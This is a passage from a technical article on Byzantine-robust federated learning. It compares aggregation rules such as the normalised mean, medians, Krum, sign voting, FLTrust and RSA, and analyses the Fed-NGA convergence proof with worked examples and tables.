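They also calculate how far the result lies from the honest average. If the attackers are far away and all push in the same direction, the squared error is exactly f/(M − 2f) times the honest spread. This formula holds up to a limit on the Byzantine share, here at most one third. In the example, the prescribed threshold is 14.2 and gives an error of 3.5, compared with 2.5 for T = 10. They present this bias as the reason Huber aggregation fails when clients' data differ greatly. But no robust rule can have a κ smaller than f/(M − 2f), so every rule has an error this large for some uploads. The bias is a fault only because a rule could have rejected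 attackers that far from everyone else.

One alternative to Huber aggregation replaces the linear part of the Huber loss with a constant, so it rejects uploads beyond the threshold entirely. It was tested on MNIST with twenty clients, six of them Byzantine, and half of the training data sorted by label. When attackers sent −7 times the honest average, it reached 96.4% accuracy, compared with 80.2% for Huber aggregation. Against an attack that hides small changes within the spread of honest uploads, it reached 93.4%, compared with 95.1% for Huber aggregation.

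### Coordinate-wise median and Krum

The coordinate-wise median uses only the rank of each entry to choose the middle value in each coordinate. It returns (4, 3) in both runs. Krum scores each upload by the sum of its squared distances to its M − f − 2 nearest neighbours (two here, with f = 1) and returns the upload with the lowest score. It picks client 5's (1.6, 1.2) when everyone is honest and client 1's (4, 3) under attack.

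Both rules are formally robust, but their guarantees are loose when there are no attackers. According to Wang and colleagues' constants, κ is 4 for both medians, 6 for Krum and 0 for Huber aggregation when no client is Byzantine. When 20% of clients are Byzantine, κ is about 7.1 for the medians, 8 for Krum and 4 for Huber aggregation. At 40% the order reverses, with κ at 36 for the medians, 18 for Krum and 79 for Huber aggregation. These are upper limits, and actual errors may be much smaller.

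*Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2021) shows that medians and Krum can make serious errors even without an attacker. If an odd number of clients each upload +1 or −1 with equal probability, the true mean is zero, but the median and Krum always return +1 or −1. In a more realistic test, half of the MNIST images belonged to one class, a quarter to a second, and so on. Models trained with the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum learnt only the two most common classes.

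The normalised mean gives the exact mean in the first case, because the uploads already have length one. It can fail when rare uploads are long. For example, if a single parameter's gradient is 50 with probability 0.1 and −1 with probability 0.9, the true gradient is 4.1, but the normalised mean is −0.8 on average and moves the parameter the wrong way.

That last example comes from *signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient and Fault Tolerant* (Bernstein, Zhao and colleagues, 2018), which uses it to show when voting on signs fails. With one parameter, dividing a gradient by its length leaves only its sign.

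### Voting on signs

With more parameters, signSGD normalises each coordinate separately. Every client uploads only the signs of its gradient's entries, and the server moves each parameter by η in the direction that the majority favours:

w ← w − η sign(Σ sign(g_m)).

A sign takes one bit instead of the 32 used for an ordinary entry, so uploads are 32 times smaller, and the server's reply is equally small. In the example, the vote is (1, 1) in both runs, although the majority for the second coordinate shrinks from 4–1 to 3–2.

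In sign voting, a Byzantine client has one vote per parameter, so it cannot concentrate its influence on a few parameters as it can under the normalised mean. But the vote discards the relative sizes of the entries. Client 3's gradient (12, 5) becomes (1, 1), which rotates it by 22°. With p parameters, the cosine between a gradient and its sign vector can be as low as 1/√p. For a large network whose gradient is concentrated in one entry, the angle between them is almost 90°.

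Bernstein and colleagues proved that sign voting converges when fewer than half of the clients are adversaries of a limited kind. Each adversary can multiply its own gradient, entry by entry, by any vector chosen before it sees that gradient. It can therefore rescale the gradient, reverse it or randomise its signs, but it cannot respond to what honest clients send. The proof assumes that the noise in each gradient entry has a symmetric distribution with a single peak, and it uses a batch size equal to the number of training steps.

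Mengoli, Moll and colleagues (2025), in *On the Byzantine Fault Tolerance of signSGD with Majority Vote*, extended the result to colluding attackers that know the true gradient and all honest uploads. Since only signs reach the server, the strongest attack is to send the opposite of every true sign. Let q be the probability that an honest client has a given sign right. On average, the right votes are then a fraction q of the honest share, and this has to exceed one half. The tolerable Byzantine share is therefore below

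1 − 1/(2q).

This is 44% for q = 0.9 but only 17% for q = 0.6. Mengoli and colleagues bound q from below using the signal-to-noise ratio S, the size of a gradient entry divided by the standard deviation of its noise:

q ≥ 1/2 + S / (2√(4 + S²)).

The formula guarantees tolerance of up to 31% attackers for S = 1 and less than 5% for S = 0.1. When Bernstein and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR10 with batches of 128, the ratio for every entry had fallen below about 1.15 by roughly the fortieth pass over the data, so the guarantee weakens late in training unless the batches grow. Both analyses also assume that all honest clients estimate the same gradient, so neither covers clients whose data differ.

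### FLTrust and trusted data

FLTrust takes its reference direction from g_0, the gradient that the server computes on its clean data, called the root dataset. If c_m is the cosine between client m's upload and g_0, the client's trust score is TS_m = max(0, c_m), and the aggregate is

(1 / Σ TS_m) Σ TS_m · (‖g_0‖ / ‖g_m‖) g_m.

If the root data give g_0 = (3, 4), the attack vector has a negative cosine with g_0, so its trust score is zero and it contributes nothing. Client 4's honest upload is perpendicular to g_0, so it contributes nothing either. The aggregate is (3.60, 3.17) without the attack and (3.47, 3.23) with it, both within about 1° of the honest average. This accuracy depends on the root data. If they had given g_0 = (4, −3), the aggregate would have been 44° off even without an attacker.

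The trust scores also explain why FLTrust can tolerate a Byzantine majority. An upload at angle φ to g_0 contributes in proportion to cos²φ along g_0, which is never negative. Its contribution perpendicular to g_0 is proportional to cos φ · sin φ, which is at most one half, at 45°. Attackers can therefore tilt the aggregate, but they cannot make its component along g_0 negative. If no upload has a positive trust score, the formula divides by zero and the server has to skip the round or use g_0.

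Cao and colleagues prove that the learned model's distance from the optimal model stays bounded for any number of attackers. They assume that the loss is strongly convex (roughly bowl-shaped, with a single minimum) and that the root data come from the same distribution as every client's data. Their bound includes the error in the server's gradient. Substituting 100 root examples and 800,000 parameters into their formula gives about 169 times a noise constant for that term. The theorem therefore gives little assurance for neural networks.

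The experiments are more persuasive. The attackers knew the aggregation rule and optimised the directions of their uploads against it. When 60% of clients were attackers, on an MNIST split in which clients' data differed little, the model's error rate was 4%, the same as for plain averaging without an attack. The root dataset had fewer than 100 examples.

Cao and colleagues also defend lengthening short updates, arguing that these more often come from honest clients, so enlarging them dilutes the attackers' influence. This holds against attackers that rely on length. But lengthening can do harm when a short honest upload is unrepresentative, as with client 4. FLTrust can remove such an upload, unlike the normalised mean. Xia and colleagues designed successors to FLTrust for encrypted aggregation. These replace the trust score with a polynomial, because clients can evaluate polynomials on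 secret shares, but they still need a representative root dataset.

### RSA and its norm penalty

Li, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *RSA*, limit each client's influence by changing the training objective. Every client m keeps its own model w_m, and a penalty ties it to the server's model w. With the Euclidean norm, the objective is to minimise

Σ (F_m(w_m) + λ‖w_m − w‖) + f_0(w),

where the sum covers the honest clients, λ sets the strength of the penalty and f_0 is a regularisation term that keeps the parameters small. Clients upload their models, and the server updates its own:

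w ← w − η (∇f_0(w) + λ Σ (w − w_m) / ‖w − w_m‖).

Each client pulls the server's model with a force of at most λ, whatever it sends. If every client has just taken one gradient step from the server's model, w − w_m is a multiple of client m's gradient, and the average pull is λ times the normalised mean. Replacing the Euclidean norm with the sum of absolute values turns the unit vectors into sign vectors. The server then adds up the signs instead of taking the majority sign in each coordinate. In the example, this gives average pulls proportional to (1, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.2).

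RSA departs from the normalised mean as training converges. If an honest client's local gradient is shorter than λ, the penalty can hold the client's model exactly at the server's. The penalty has a kink at that point, which lets its pull match the client's gradient in length as well as direction. The honest clients' pulls then add up to the ordinary sum of their gradients, which is zero at the true optimum. Li and colleagues prove that the penalised problem has the same solution as the original one if λ is at least as large as the longest honest local gradient at that solution.

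When clients' data differ greatly, their local gradients at the optimum are long, so λ must be large, which also gives attackers more influence. The proven bound on the squared error grows with the square of λ and of the number of attackers. The RSA paper therefore recommends a λ somewhat below the level that guarantees agreement. In its MNIST tests of the version with absolute values, λ was between 0.01 and 0.1 for evenly mixed data, and 0.5 when each digit belonged to just two of the twenty clients. In the second setting, eight Byzantine clients copied an honest client's messages. RSA came close to 60%, the best accuracy possible with four digits missing, while Krum and both medians failed. The theory covers only strongly convex losses, and these tests used a simple linear classifier.

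### Results and requirements side by side

In the next table, the error is the angle between a rule's output and the honest average in the same run.

| Rule | All honest | Error | Client 5 Byzantine | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | (4.68, 4.12) | 0° | (−3.64, −2.12) | 169° |
| Normalised mean | (0.74, 0.38) | 14° | (0.42, 0.14) | 23° |
| Clipping, c = 5 | (2.59, 2.03) | 3° | (1.47, 1.19) | 3° |
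| Geometric median | (4, 3) | 4° | (4, 3) | 5° |
| Huber, T = 10 | (4.68, 4.12) | 0° | (3.47, 3.33) | 2° |
| Coordinate-wise median | (4, 3) | 4° | (4, 3) | 5° |
| Krum, f = 1 | (1.6, 1.2) | 4° | (4, 3) | 5° |
| Sign vote | (1, 1) | 4° | (1, 1) | 3° |
| FLTrust, g_0 = (3, 4) | (3.60, 3.17) | 0° | (3.47, 3.23) | 1° |
| RSA, absolute values | (1, 0.6) | 10° | (0.6, 0.2) | 23° |

Only the plain mean fails under this attack. Of the other rules, the normalised mean and RSA have the largest errors, because both give client 4's upload full weight even though it is short. The comparison puts these two at a disadvantage, since the attack points almost directly against the honest average and the remaining rules handle that easily. An attacker that knew which rule the server used would choose its vector to suit that rule. The thresholds and the server's gradient also suit these uploads, and a real server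 would have to find such settings without knowing which clients are honest.

| Rule | What it keeps of an upload | What the server needs in advance | Server work per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised mean | Direction | Nothing | O(pM) |
| Fixed clipping | Direction, and length up to c | Threshold | O(pM) |
| Geometric median | Direction as seen from the median | Nothing | O(pM) per search step |
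| Huber | Everything near the centre, only direction further out | Threshold suited to the honest spread | O(pM) per search step |
| Coordinate-wise median | Rank of each entry | Nothing | About O(pM) |
| Krum | All of one upload, nothing of the others | Limit on the number of attackers | O(pM²) |
| Sign vote | Sign of each entry | Nothing | O(pM), on single bits |
| FLTrust | Direction, weighted by agreement with g_0 | Clean, representative data | O(pM), plus training on the root data |
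| RSA | Direction or signs of the difference from the server's model | Penalty λ | O(pM) |

RSA's server needs little computation, but every client has to store its own model between rounds, so the method suits a few hospitals better than phones that take part once. Huber aggregation may need less information than the table lists. If all clients draw their data from the same distribution, the threshold can be set from the sampling noise alone, and *A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* sets it without knowing the Byzantine share when datasets are equal in size. When clients' distributions differ, the method of Wang and colleagues needs an estimate of the number of attackers, and training can diverge if that estimate is too low. Overestimating the number only loosens the guarantee.

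## How the honest share determines the guaranteed direction

The normalised mean is not a robust aggregation rule, so it is not guaranteed to stay close to the honest average. Training does not require this closeness, because a small enough step reduces the loss whenever the aggregate has a positive component along the true gradient. The guaranteed size of that component depends only on the honest share C and the alignment R.

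### The alignment inequality

Let u be the unit vector along ∇F(w). The component of the normalised mean G along u is the dot product ⟨G, u⟩. Each normalised upload has length one, so its dot product with u is simply the cosine c_m of the angle between client m's upload and the true gradient. Splitting the clients into two groups gives

⟨G, u⟩ = Σ_honest α_m c_m + Σ_Byzantine α_m c_m.

By the definition of R, the first sum equals CR. The second sum cannot fall below −(1 − C), because the Byzantine weights add up to 1 − C and no cosine is less than −1. Therefore

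⟨G, u⟩ ≥ CR − (1 − C).

The right-hand side is positive when the ratio of Byzantine to honest weight, (1 − C)/C, is below R. In terms of the Byzantine share alone, the condition is

1 − C < R / (1 + R).

In the worst case, one Byzantine client cancels 1/R honest clients of the same weight. At R = 0.1, a single attacker undoes the work of ten. (The inequality generalises a step in the Fed-NGA proof. Its form in terms of R and the table below are elementary and come from no paper.)

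| Alignment R | Angle, if all honest clients are equally far off | Tolerated Byzantine share | Most attackers among 50 equal clients | Guaranteed component at a 10% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 50% | 24 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 26° | 47% | 23 | 0.71 |
| 0.71 | 45° | 41% | 20 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 60° | 33% | 16 | 0.35 |
| 0.25 | 76° | 20% | 9 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 84° | 9% | 4 | −0.01 |

The familiar condition that attackers must hold less than half the weight is therefore sufficient only in the first row. An honest majority outweighs the attackers if all its gradients point in the same direction. When honest gradients disagree, they partly cancel, while attackers can coordinate so that theirs don't.

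The same formula applies to sign voting. With a single parameter, an upload's cosine with the true gradient is 1 if its sign is right and −1 if it is wrong. If an honest client has the right sign with probability q, then R = 2q − 1, and R/(1 + R) equals 1 − 1/(2q), the limit that Mengoli and colleagues derived for each coordinate of signSGD.

### Fed-NGA's condition as a special case

Zuo and colleagues do not use R. Their theorem for directional bounds instead requires

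(2 − θ′²/2 − σ′)C − 1 > 0.

This is the alignment inequality with R = 1 − θ′²/2 − σ′, since CR − (1 − C) = (1 + R)C − 1. The value of R comes from two steps.

The first step deals with differences in data. For any two unit vectors a and b,

‖a − b‖² = 2 − 2 cos(a, b),

so the cosine is 1 − ‖a − b‖²/2. The cosine between a client's full gradient and the global gradient is therefore at least 1 − θ′²/2. A θ′ of 1 allows clients to be 60° off.

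The second step accounts for minibatch sampling, which moves a client's direction by an expected distance of at most σ′. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the dot product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths, so this shift can lower the component along u by at most the length of the shift. The expected cosine is then at least 1 − θ′²/2 − σ′. Zuo and colleagues apply the same inequality to the Byzantine uploads, which gives the term −(1 − C).

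The condition squares the heterogeneity bound but not the noise bound σ′, so it is much more sensitive to noise. The noise term has to be linear if only the average distance of the noise is known. Suppose a client's minibatch gradient points in exactly the right direction 90% of the time and in exactly the opposite direction 10% of the time. The average distance is 0.2 and the average cosine is 0.8, a loss of exactly σ′. Ordinary minibatch noise instead displaces the direction by a similar distance each time, and if the clients' data are alike, a distance of 0.2 lowers the average cosine by only 0.02. The condition is therefore sufficient but often far from necessary. If σ′ reaches 1, the condition fails even without attackers.

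Zuo and colleagues also state that Fed-NGA converges as long as the corrupted fraction of the data is below one half. Their other theorem, which uses the ordinary bounds θ and σ, supports this in a limited sense. Its proof first considers cases in which the true gradient is at least ρ times as long as an honest upload's distance from it. In these cases the same inequality holds with R = (ρ − 1)/(ρ + 1), which tolerates a Byzantine share of up to (ρ − 1)/(2ρ). Since ρ can be as large as necessary, the theorem covers every share below one half. But at a 40% share ρ has to exceed 5, so the direction is guaranteed only while the gradient is more than five times as long as that distance. In the remaining cases the proof adds an error term instead of guaranteeing the direction.

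A sharper estimate relaxes this requirement considerably. An error of relative length 1/ρ can turn a vector by at most arcsin(1/ρ), so the cosine is at least √(1 − 1/ρ²). At a 40% share, ρ then needs to exceed only 1.34. (This is elementary geometry and not part of the published proof.)

### How minibatch noise lowers the alignment

In a model with many parameters, minibatch noise is nearly perpendicular to the gradient. A random direction in p dimensions typically has a cosine of about 1/√p with any fixed direction, or about 0.001 for the CIFAR10 network with 800,000 parameters. Noise ten times as long as the gradient would then change the upload's component along the gradient by only about 1%. But the noise still makes the upload longer, so normalisation shrinks the useful part along with the rest.

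Suppose the noise is s times as long as the gradient and perpendicular to it. By Pythagoras, the upload is √(1 + s²) times as long as the gradient, so

R ≈ 1 / √(1 + s²).

Real noise is less evenly spread over the parameters, so individual clients' cosines vary more than this calculation suggests. Their average should stay close to the formula if the noise is as likely to point along the gradient as against it. The next table compares the tolerated share under this formula with the share that Fed-NGA's condition guarantees for the same noise. It assumes that all clients have the same data distribution. (Both columns are elementary calculations.)

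| Noise length relative to gradient, s | Alignment R | Tolerated Byzantine share | Share guaranteed by Fed-NGA's condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 47% | 35% |
| 1 | 0.71 | 41% | 19% |
| 3 | 0.32 | 24% | none |
| 10 | 0.10 | 9% | none |
| 30 | 0.03 | 3% | none |

A batch 100 times larger reduces the noise to a tenth of its length. This would lower s from 10 to 1 and raise the tolerated share of malicious clients from 9% to 41%.

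Measurements of the gradient noise scale show which values of s are realistic. This scale is the total variance of single-example gradients divided by the squared length of the true gradient, so s² is the noise scale divided by the batch size. *OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded the noise scale over more than 400 training runs. It reached tens of thousands of images for residual networks classifying CIFAR10 images, was in the hundreds of images for image-generating diffusion models, and reached about a million tokens for language models. With the batch size of 32 used for Fed-NGA, a noise scale of 10,000 gives s = 17.7 and a tolerated share of 5%, while a noise scale of 300 gives a tolerated share of 24%.

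The noise scale rises as training progresses because the gradient shrinks faster than the noise. The tolerated share of malicious clients therefore falls during training, as it does for sign voting.

These figures do not transfer directly to the Fed-NGA experiments, which used smaller networks and shorter runs. In one experiment, attackers with a 40% share sent the exact opposite of the sum of the honest uploads, and Fed-NGA still reached 50.7% accuracy on CIFAR10, compared with 54.5% without an attack. The alignment inequality also holds for the direction of that sum, so the aggregate follows the honest sum only if the honest uploads have an average cosine of more than 0.4/0.6 = 0.67 with it. With about thirty honest clients and perpendicular noise, this would require a noise scale below about 43 images, even if the clients' data did not differ. Either the gradients were unusually consistent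 or most of the learning happened early, when they still agreed. The second explanation is plausible because the reported accuracies are the highest reached during each run, but measuring the cosines would settle the question.

### Batch size under attack

Combining the noise formula with the alignment inequality gives the smallest batch that still guarantees a positive component:

batch size > noise scale × (1 − C)² / (2C − 1).

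A larger batch also means fewer rounds for the same amount of computation. If every round moves the model by the same η, the batch that gives the most guaranteed progress per example is the one that maximises the guaranteed component divided by the batch size. The table shows both batch sizes for a noise scale of 10,000 images. (These are elementary calculations too.)

| Byzantine share | Largest tolerable s | Smallest batch per client | Batch with most guaranteed progress per example |
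|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.9 | 125 | about 470 |
| 20% | 3.9 | 667 | about 2,200 |
| 30% | 2.1 | 2,250 | about 6,200 |
| 40% | 1.1 | 8,000 | about 19,000 |

Clients may not have that many examples. When fifty clients share the 50,000 CIFAR10 training images equally, each has 1,000. A client that uses all of its images has no sampling noise as measured by σ, but those images are a random sample of the whole dataset, so its full gradient still differs from the global one. At a noise scale of 10,000, this difference is about 3.1 times as long as the global gradient, which limits the tolerated share of malicious clients to about 23%. Larger batches cannot raise this limit, and the gradients would differ even more if the clients' data were distributed differently.

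Yang, Shi and Li (2024), in *On the Effect of Batch Size in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, studied the same trade-off for robust aggregation rules. They fixed the total number of gradients that honest workers compute. A larger batch then reduces the scatter of the honest uploads, and with it the error that attackers can cause, but leaves fewer updates. Writing δ for the Byzantine share, M for the number of workers and c for a constant of the aggregation rule, they proved that the batch size minimising their error bound is proportional to

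[ δ(1 + cδM) / (1 − δ) ]^(1/3).

The batch size given by the formula increases with δ and falls to zero when there are no attackers. Yang and colleagues warn that this is not a reason to use tiny batches, which would need a huge number of communication rounds.

The experiment to test this prediction used a 20-layer residual network trained on CIFAR10 with eight workers, each holding a random eighth of the data. The attackers uploaded the honest average with a shift small enough to stay within the spread of honest uploads. The table gives the final test accuracies for two of the four rules tested.

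| Images per worker per round | Geometric median, no attack | Geometric median, 1 of 8 Byzantine | Geometric median, 3 of 8 Byzantine | Coordinate-wise median, 3 of 8 Byzantine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 92.0% | 83.8% | 63.1% | 33.1% |
| 128 | 90.9% | 89.7% | 82.1% | 66.4% |
| 256 | 89.3% | 88.0% | 87.6% | 82.5% |
| 512 | 88.2% | 87.7% | 87.0% | 83.3% |
| 1,024 | 86.5% | 85.9% | 84.8% | 80.9% |

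The smallest batch was best without an attack but by far the worst with three attackers, when the coordinate-wise median scored 50 percentage points lower than with a batch of 512. According to the formula, going from one attacker to three should increase the best batch size by a factor of 1.4 to 2.1, depending on c and allowing for the smaller number of honest workers. The best batch size tested doubled for the geometric median and quadrupled for the coordinate-wise median, a reasonable match given that the batch sizes were powers of two. Larger batches were also faster. With centred clipping and no attack, the whole run took 2,007 seconds at a batch size of 32 and 315 seconds at 512.

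The benefit of larger batches depends on the attack. *On the Optimal Batch Size for Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yang, Shi and Li, 2023), an earlier version of the same work, also gives results at every batch size for attackers that send a negative multiple of the honest average. With three such attackers, increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 images raised the geometric median's accuracy from 78.4% to 84.1% but lowered the coordinate-wise median's from 84.0% to 79.2%. Krum stayed at 10%, the level of guessing, at every batch size. Larger batches reduce the spread of honest uploads, so they mainly help against attackers that hide within that spread.

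Larger batches help the normalised mean for a different reason. Its worst attacker does not hide, and a larger batch increases the useful part of each honest unit vector. The experiments of Yang and colleagues do not test this directly, because all their workers used momentum and the only method with normalisation, their own, scales only the aggregated vector. This server-side normalisation raised the coordinate-wise median's accuracy from 33.1% to 61.3% at a batch size of 32 under the hidden attack, but it does not limit what any one client contributes.

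### How pessimistic is the worst case?

The inequality assumes that every Byzantine client points exactly against the true gradient. If the attackers' average cosine with the gradient is b, the aggregate's component along the gradient is CR + (1 − C)b, which equals the bound only at b = −1. Attackers that push at right angles to the gradient have b = 0 and leave a component of CR, which is positive at any Byzantine share if R is positive. They can still tilt the aggregate and make the model drift, but they do not reverse its progress.

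Attackers that imitate honest clients may even contribute to progress. *Byzantine-robust Federated Learning through Collaborative Malicious Gradient Filtering* (2021) shows that an upload shifted slightly away from the honest average can have a larger cosine with it than some honest uploads do. A server that filtered by angle might then discard an honest upload and keep the malicious one. Under the normalised mean, the malicious upload still points mostly in the right direction, so the attacker loses most of its influence by imitating honest clients.

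Attackers have to know the true gradient to reach b = −1. If they see only the current round's uploads, they have to estimate it from noisy vectors, and the best simple estimate is the honest sum. With fifty equal clients, s = 10 and independent noise of equal length, the cosine between this sum and the true gradient is only about 0.55. The expected component then stays positive with up to seven attackers uploading the reverse of the sum's direction, compared with up to four attackers that know the gradient exactly. Attackers that combine estimates from several rounds would come closer to the worst case.

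### Why a positive component may not be enough

A positive component means that the loss falls at the start of the step. Whether it is lower at the end depends on the step's length. If L is a bound on how fast the gradient can change per unit of distance, and K = CR − (1 − C) is the guaranteed component, then

F(w − ηG) ≤ F(w) − ηK‖∇F(w)‖ + Lη²/2.

Zuo and colleagues prove this inequality for the expected loss, with their own expression in place of K. The last term uses the fact that G is never longer than one. The bound guarantees a decrease only if

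η < 2K‖∇F(w)‖ / L.

Attackers can therefore slow training well before they can reverse it. At a Byzantine share of 10%, lowering R from 1 to 0.2 reduces K from 0.8 to 0.08, so the largest safe step is a tenth as long. The largest safe step also shrinks as the gradient shrinks, but a normalised method's step does not shrink by itself. Summing the inequality over all rounds, with a falling learning rate, gives the convergence theorem.

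The limit on η is often too strict because noisy unit vectors partly cancel. With fifty honest clients and s = 10, the squared length of G is about 0.03 rather than 1, so the last term is about 33 times smaller than the bound allows. Attackers who all send the same vector can make G longer again.

### What the average alignment hides

The same R can describe very different groups of clients. With an alignment of 0.5, every honest client's gradient may be 60° off the true gradient, or three quarters of the honest gradients may point exactly along it and one quarter exactly against it. The guaranteed component is the same in both cases, but in the second, every step in the right direction raises the loss of the opposed quarter, at least initially. Fed-NGA's condition treats the two groups differently because θ′ must hold for every honest client. θ′ equals 1 for the first group and 2 for the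 second, where the condition fails even without attackers. The average alignment still gives a useful guarantee for the second group.

R also depends on which clients become Byzantine. Suppose there are twenty equal clients, of which fifteen point along the gradient and five against it. If R stayed at 0.5, the group could tolerate six attackers. But an adversary that can choose which clients to take over would choose aligned ones. After five takeovers, ten clients point along the gradient and ten against it, so the component along the gradient is zero. The group therefore tolerates only four attackers. The attackers only have to point against the gradient, as honest clients with unusual data also do.

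A server cannot easily measure R during training. *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) describes resilience in terms of the largest angle between the aggregate and the true gradient, and notes that this angle is hard to estimate because it depends on the unknown gradient, the data and the attack. Without attackers, the server could estimate the noise scale by comparing the lengths of individual uploads with the length of their average, much as Aach and colleagues did across the processors of a single training run. But one Byzantine client could distort that estimate by uploading a long vector.

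## The convergence proof and the error it leaves

The alignment R can change from round to round, but a convergence proof requires bounds that hold throughout training. The main theorem for Fed-NGA (Theorem 3.7 in the NeurIPS version) therefore uses the fixed bounds σ and θ. Zuo and colleagues prove that the gradient shrinks on average, but only down to a residual error proportional to σ + θ.

### The loss in one round

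The proof assumes that the loss is smooth, meaning that the bound L on how fast its gradient changes holds everywhere. Since the normalised mean G is never longer than one, each round then satisfies

F(w − ηG) ≤ F(w) − η⟨∇F(w), G⟩ + Lη²/2.

The proof requires a lower bound on the dot product ⟨∇F(w), G⟩. Byzantine clients can reduce the dot product by at most (1 − C)‖∇F(w)‖, as in the alignment inequality.

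For an honest client, let e_m = g_m − ∇F(w) be the error in its upload. It combines minibatch noise with differences between clients' data, so its expected length is at most σ + θ. An upload points roughly along the gradient if its error is short, but may point anywhere if the error is long. Zuo and colleagues separate these cases with a number ρ greater than one, which appears only in the proof.

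Suppose first that ‖∇F‖ ≥ ρ‖e_m‖. The dot product of the gradient with the upload is then at least (1 − 1/ρ)‖∇F‖², and the upload is at most (1 + 1/ρ)‖∇F‖ long. Dividing the first quantity by the second gives

⟨∇F, g_m/‖g_m‖⟩ ≥ (ρ − 1)/(ρ + 1) · ‖∇F‖.

If ‖∇F‖ < ρ‖e_m‖, the client might point directly backwards, and the dot product could be as low as −‖∇F‖. That is lower than the previous bound by 2ρ/(ρ + 1) · ‖∇F‖, which is less than 2ρ²/(ρ + 1) · ‖e_m‖. Every honest upload therefore satisfies

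⟨∇F, g_m/‖g_m‖⟩ ≥ (ρ − 1)/(ρ + 1) · ‖∇F‖ − 2ρ²/(ρ + 1) · ‖e_m‖.

The published proof contains three small mistakes at this point. It uses an equals sign where only an inequality holds, and the next line has a plus sign that should be a minus. It also takes the expectation separately in each case, although the minibatch determines which case applies. They don't affect the result, because the combined inequality holds for every minibatch, so the expectation can be taken afterwards.

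Adding up the honest clients and subtracting the Byzantine contribution gives

E⟨∇F, G⟩ ≥ (2ρC/(ρ + 1) − 1)‖∇F‖ − 2ρ²C/(ρ + 1) · (σ + θ).

### The sum over all rounds

Adding the one-round inequalities for T rounds cancels every intermediate value of the loss. Let η_t be the learning rate in round t, and let A be the average of the expected gradient lengths E‖∇F(w(t))‖, weighted by the learning rates. Dividing by Σ η_t gives Theorem 3.7:

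(2ρC/(ρ + 1) − 1) · A ≤ (F(w(0)) − F(w(T))) / Σ η_t + L Σ η_t² / (2 Σ η_t) + 2ρ²C/(ρ + 1) · (σ + θ).

The factor on the left has to be positive, which requires ρ > 1/(2C − 1).

The first term on the right is the total fall in the loss divided by the total length of the steps. It tends to zero if the step lengths sum to infinity and the loss is bounded below, as cross-entropy is because it is never negative. The second term comes from the curvature of the loss and depends on the step sizes. The third contains neither T nor η, so more rounds or smaller steps do not reduce it.

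A small average does not guarantee that the last model has a small gradient. It guarantees only that some round had a gradient no longer than A, and the server does not know which round. If the server picks a round at random, with probability proportional to that round's learning rate, the expected gradient length of the chosen model is exactly A.

The global loss in the theorem includes the data held by Byzantine clients, which they may never use for training. If all honest clients have the same gradient h and the loss on the Byzantine clients' data has gradient b, every honest gradient is (1 − C)‖h − b‖ away from the global one, so θ can be positive even though the honest clients agree. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L_0, L_1)-Smoothness* (Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues, 2026) defines the loss over honest workers only, which removes this part of θ. The Fed-NGA proof also works with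 that definition, since it never uses the Byzantine clients' losses.

### The error from step size

Because normalised steps do not shrink near a minimum, the model can jump back and forth across it. An elementary example, not taken from any paper, is the one-parameter loss F(w) = Lw²/2 with a single honest client and a constant η. From w = η/2, one step moves the model to −η/2 and the next moves it back. The gradient's length stays at Lη/2 however long training lasts. For a constant η, the theorem's second term is also Lη/2, so it cannot be improved in general.

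Zuo and colleagues remove this error with the schedule

η_t = η / (t + c)^(1/2+δ),

where δ lies between 0 and 1/2 and the constant c controls how quickly the early steps shrink. The squares of these step sizes have a finite sum, while the steps themselves add up to an amount that grows like T^(1/2−δ). The first two terms of the bound therefore fall at the rate 1/T^(1/2−δ).

A small δ is much better than a large one. Reducing these terms tenfold takes about 316 times as many rounds at δ = 0.1 and 10,000 times as many at δ = 0.25. Setting δ to zero would do better still, although it lies outside the stated range. The sum of squares then grows without limit, but only like log T, and the terms fall like (log T)/√T. If the server fixes T in advance, it can also use a constant step. Writing D for the amount by which the loss can still fall, the best choice is

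η = √(2D / (LT)),

which makes the two terms add up to √(2DL/T). (These comparisons are elementary calculations.)

The published experiments used longer steps than this analysis recommends. The curvature term in the bound is L/2 times a weighted average of the step sizes. In the 2024 version, Zuo and colleagues kept η at 0.02 for 10,000 rounds, which makes this term 0.01L. Their later CIFAR10 runs lowered η only from 1 to about 0.71 over 500 rounds, so the term lies between 0.35L and 0.5L. For an untrained ten-class classifier, whose cross-entropy is about 2.3, the constant step that minimises the bound over 500 rounds would be about 0.1 even with L as low as 1, and shorter with a larger L. The long steps evidently worked in practice, but the theorem does not explain why.

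The constant L may not even exist for a neural network. Bolatov and colleagues give ‖x‖⁴ as a simple function whose curvature has no upper limit. They replace L with L_0 plus L_1 times the length of the gradient, so the loss may curve more where it is steep. Normalised steps suit this assumption because a steep slope does not make them longer. In the Fed-NGA proof, the replacement would add a term of order η²L_1‖∇F‖ per round. For short steps this is small compared with the guaranteed progress, which is of order η‖∇F‖, so the residual error would stay the same. (This extension is an elementary observation.)

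### The residual at the best ρ

The third term of the theorem is not yet a bound on the gradient, because the average A is multiplied by a factor smaller than one. Dividing by that factor gives a residual error of

2ρ²C(σ + θ) / ((2C − 1)ρ − 1).

Since ρ exists only in the proof, it can take whatever value makes this expression smallest. Setting the derivative to zero gives ρ = 2/(2C − 1), and the residual becomes

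8C(σ + θ) / (2C − 1)².

The formula follows easily from Zuo and colleagues' theorem, though they do not take this step. Without attackers, C = 1 and the residual is 8(σ + θ).

Zuo and colleagues remark that the error falls to σ + θ without attackers. If C = 1, the third term approaches σ + θ as ρ approaches 1. But the factor multiplying A then approaches zero, which leaves the inequality with no limit on the gradient. The next table shows both quantities for C = 1.

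| ρ | Factor multiplying A | Third term, as a multiple of σ + θ | Resulting residual, as a multiple of σ + θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 0.005 | 1.02 | 204 |
| 1.1 | 0.048 | 1.15 | 24.2 |
| 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 9 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 2.67 | 8 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 8.33 | 12.5 |

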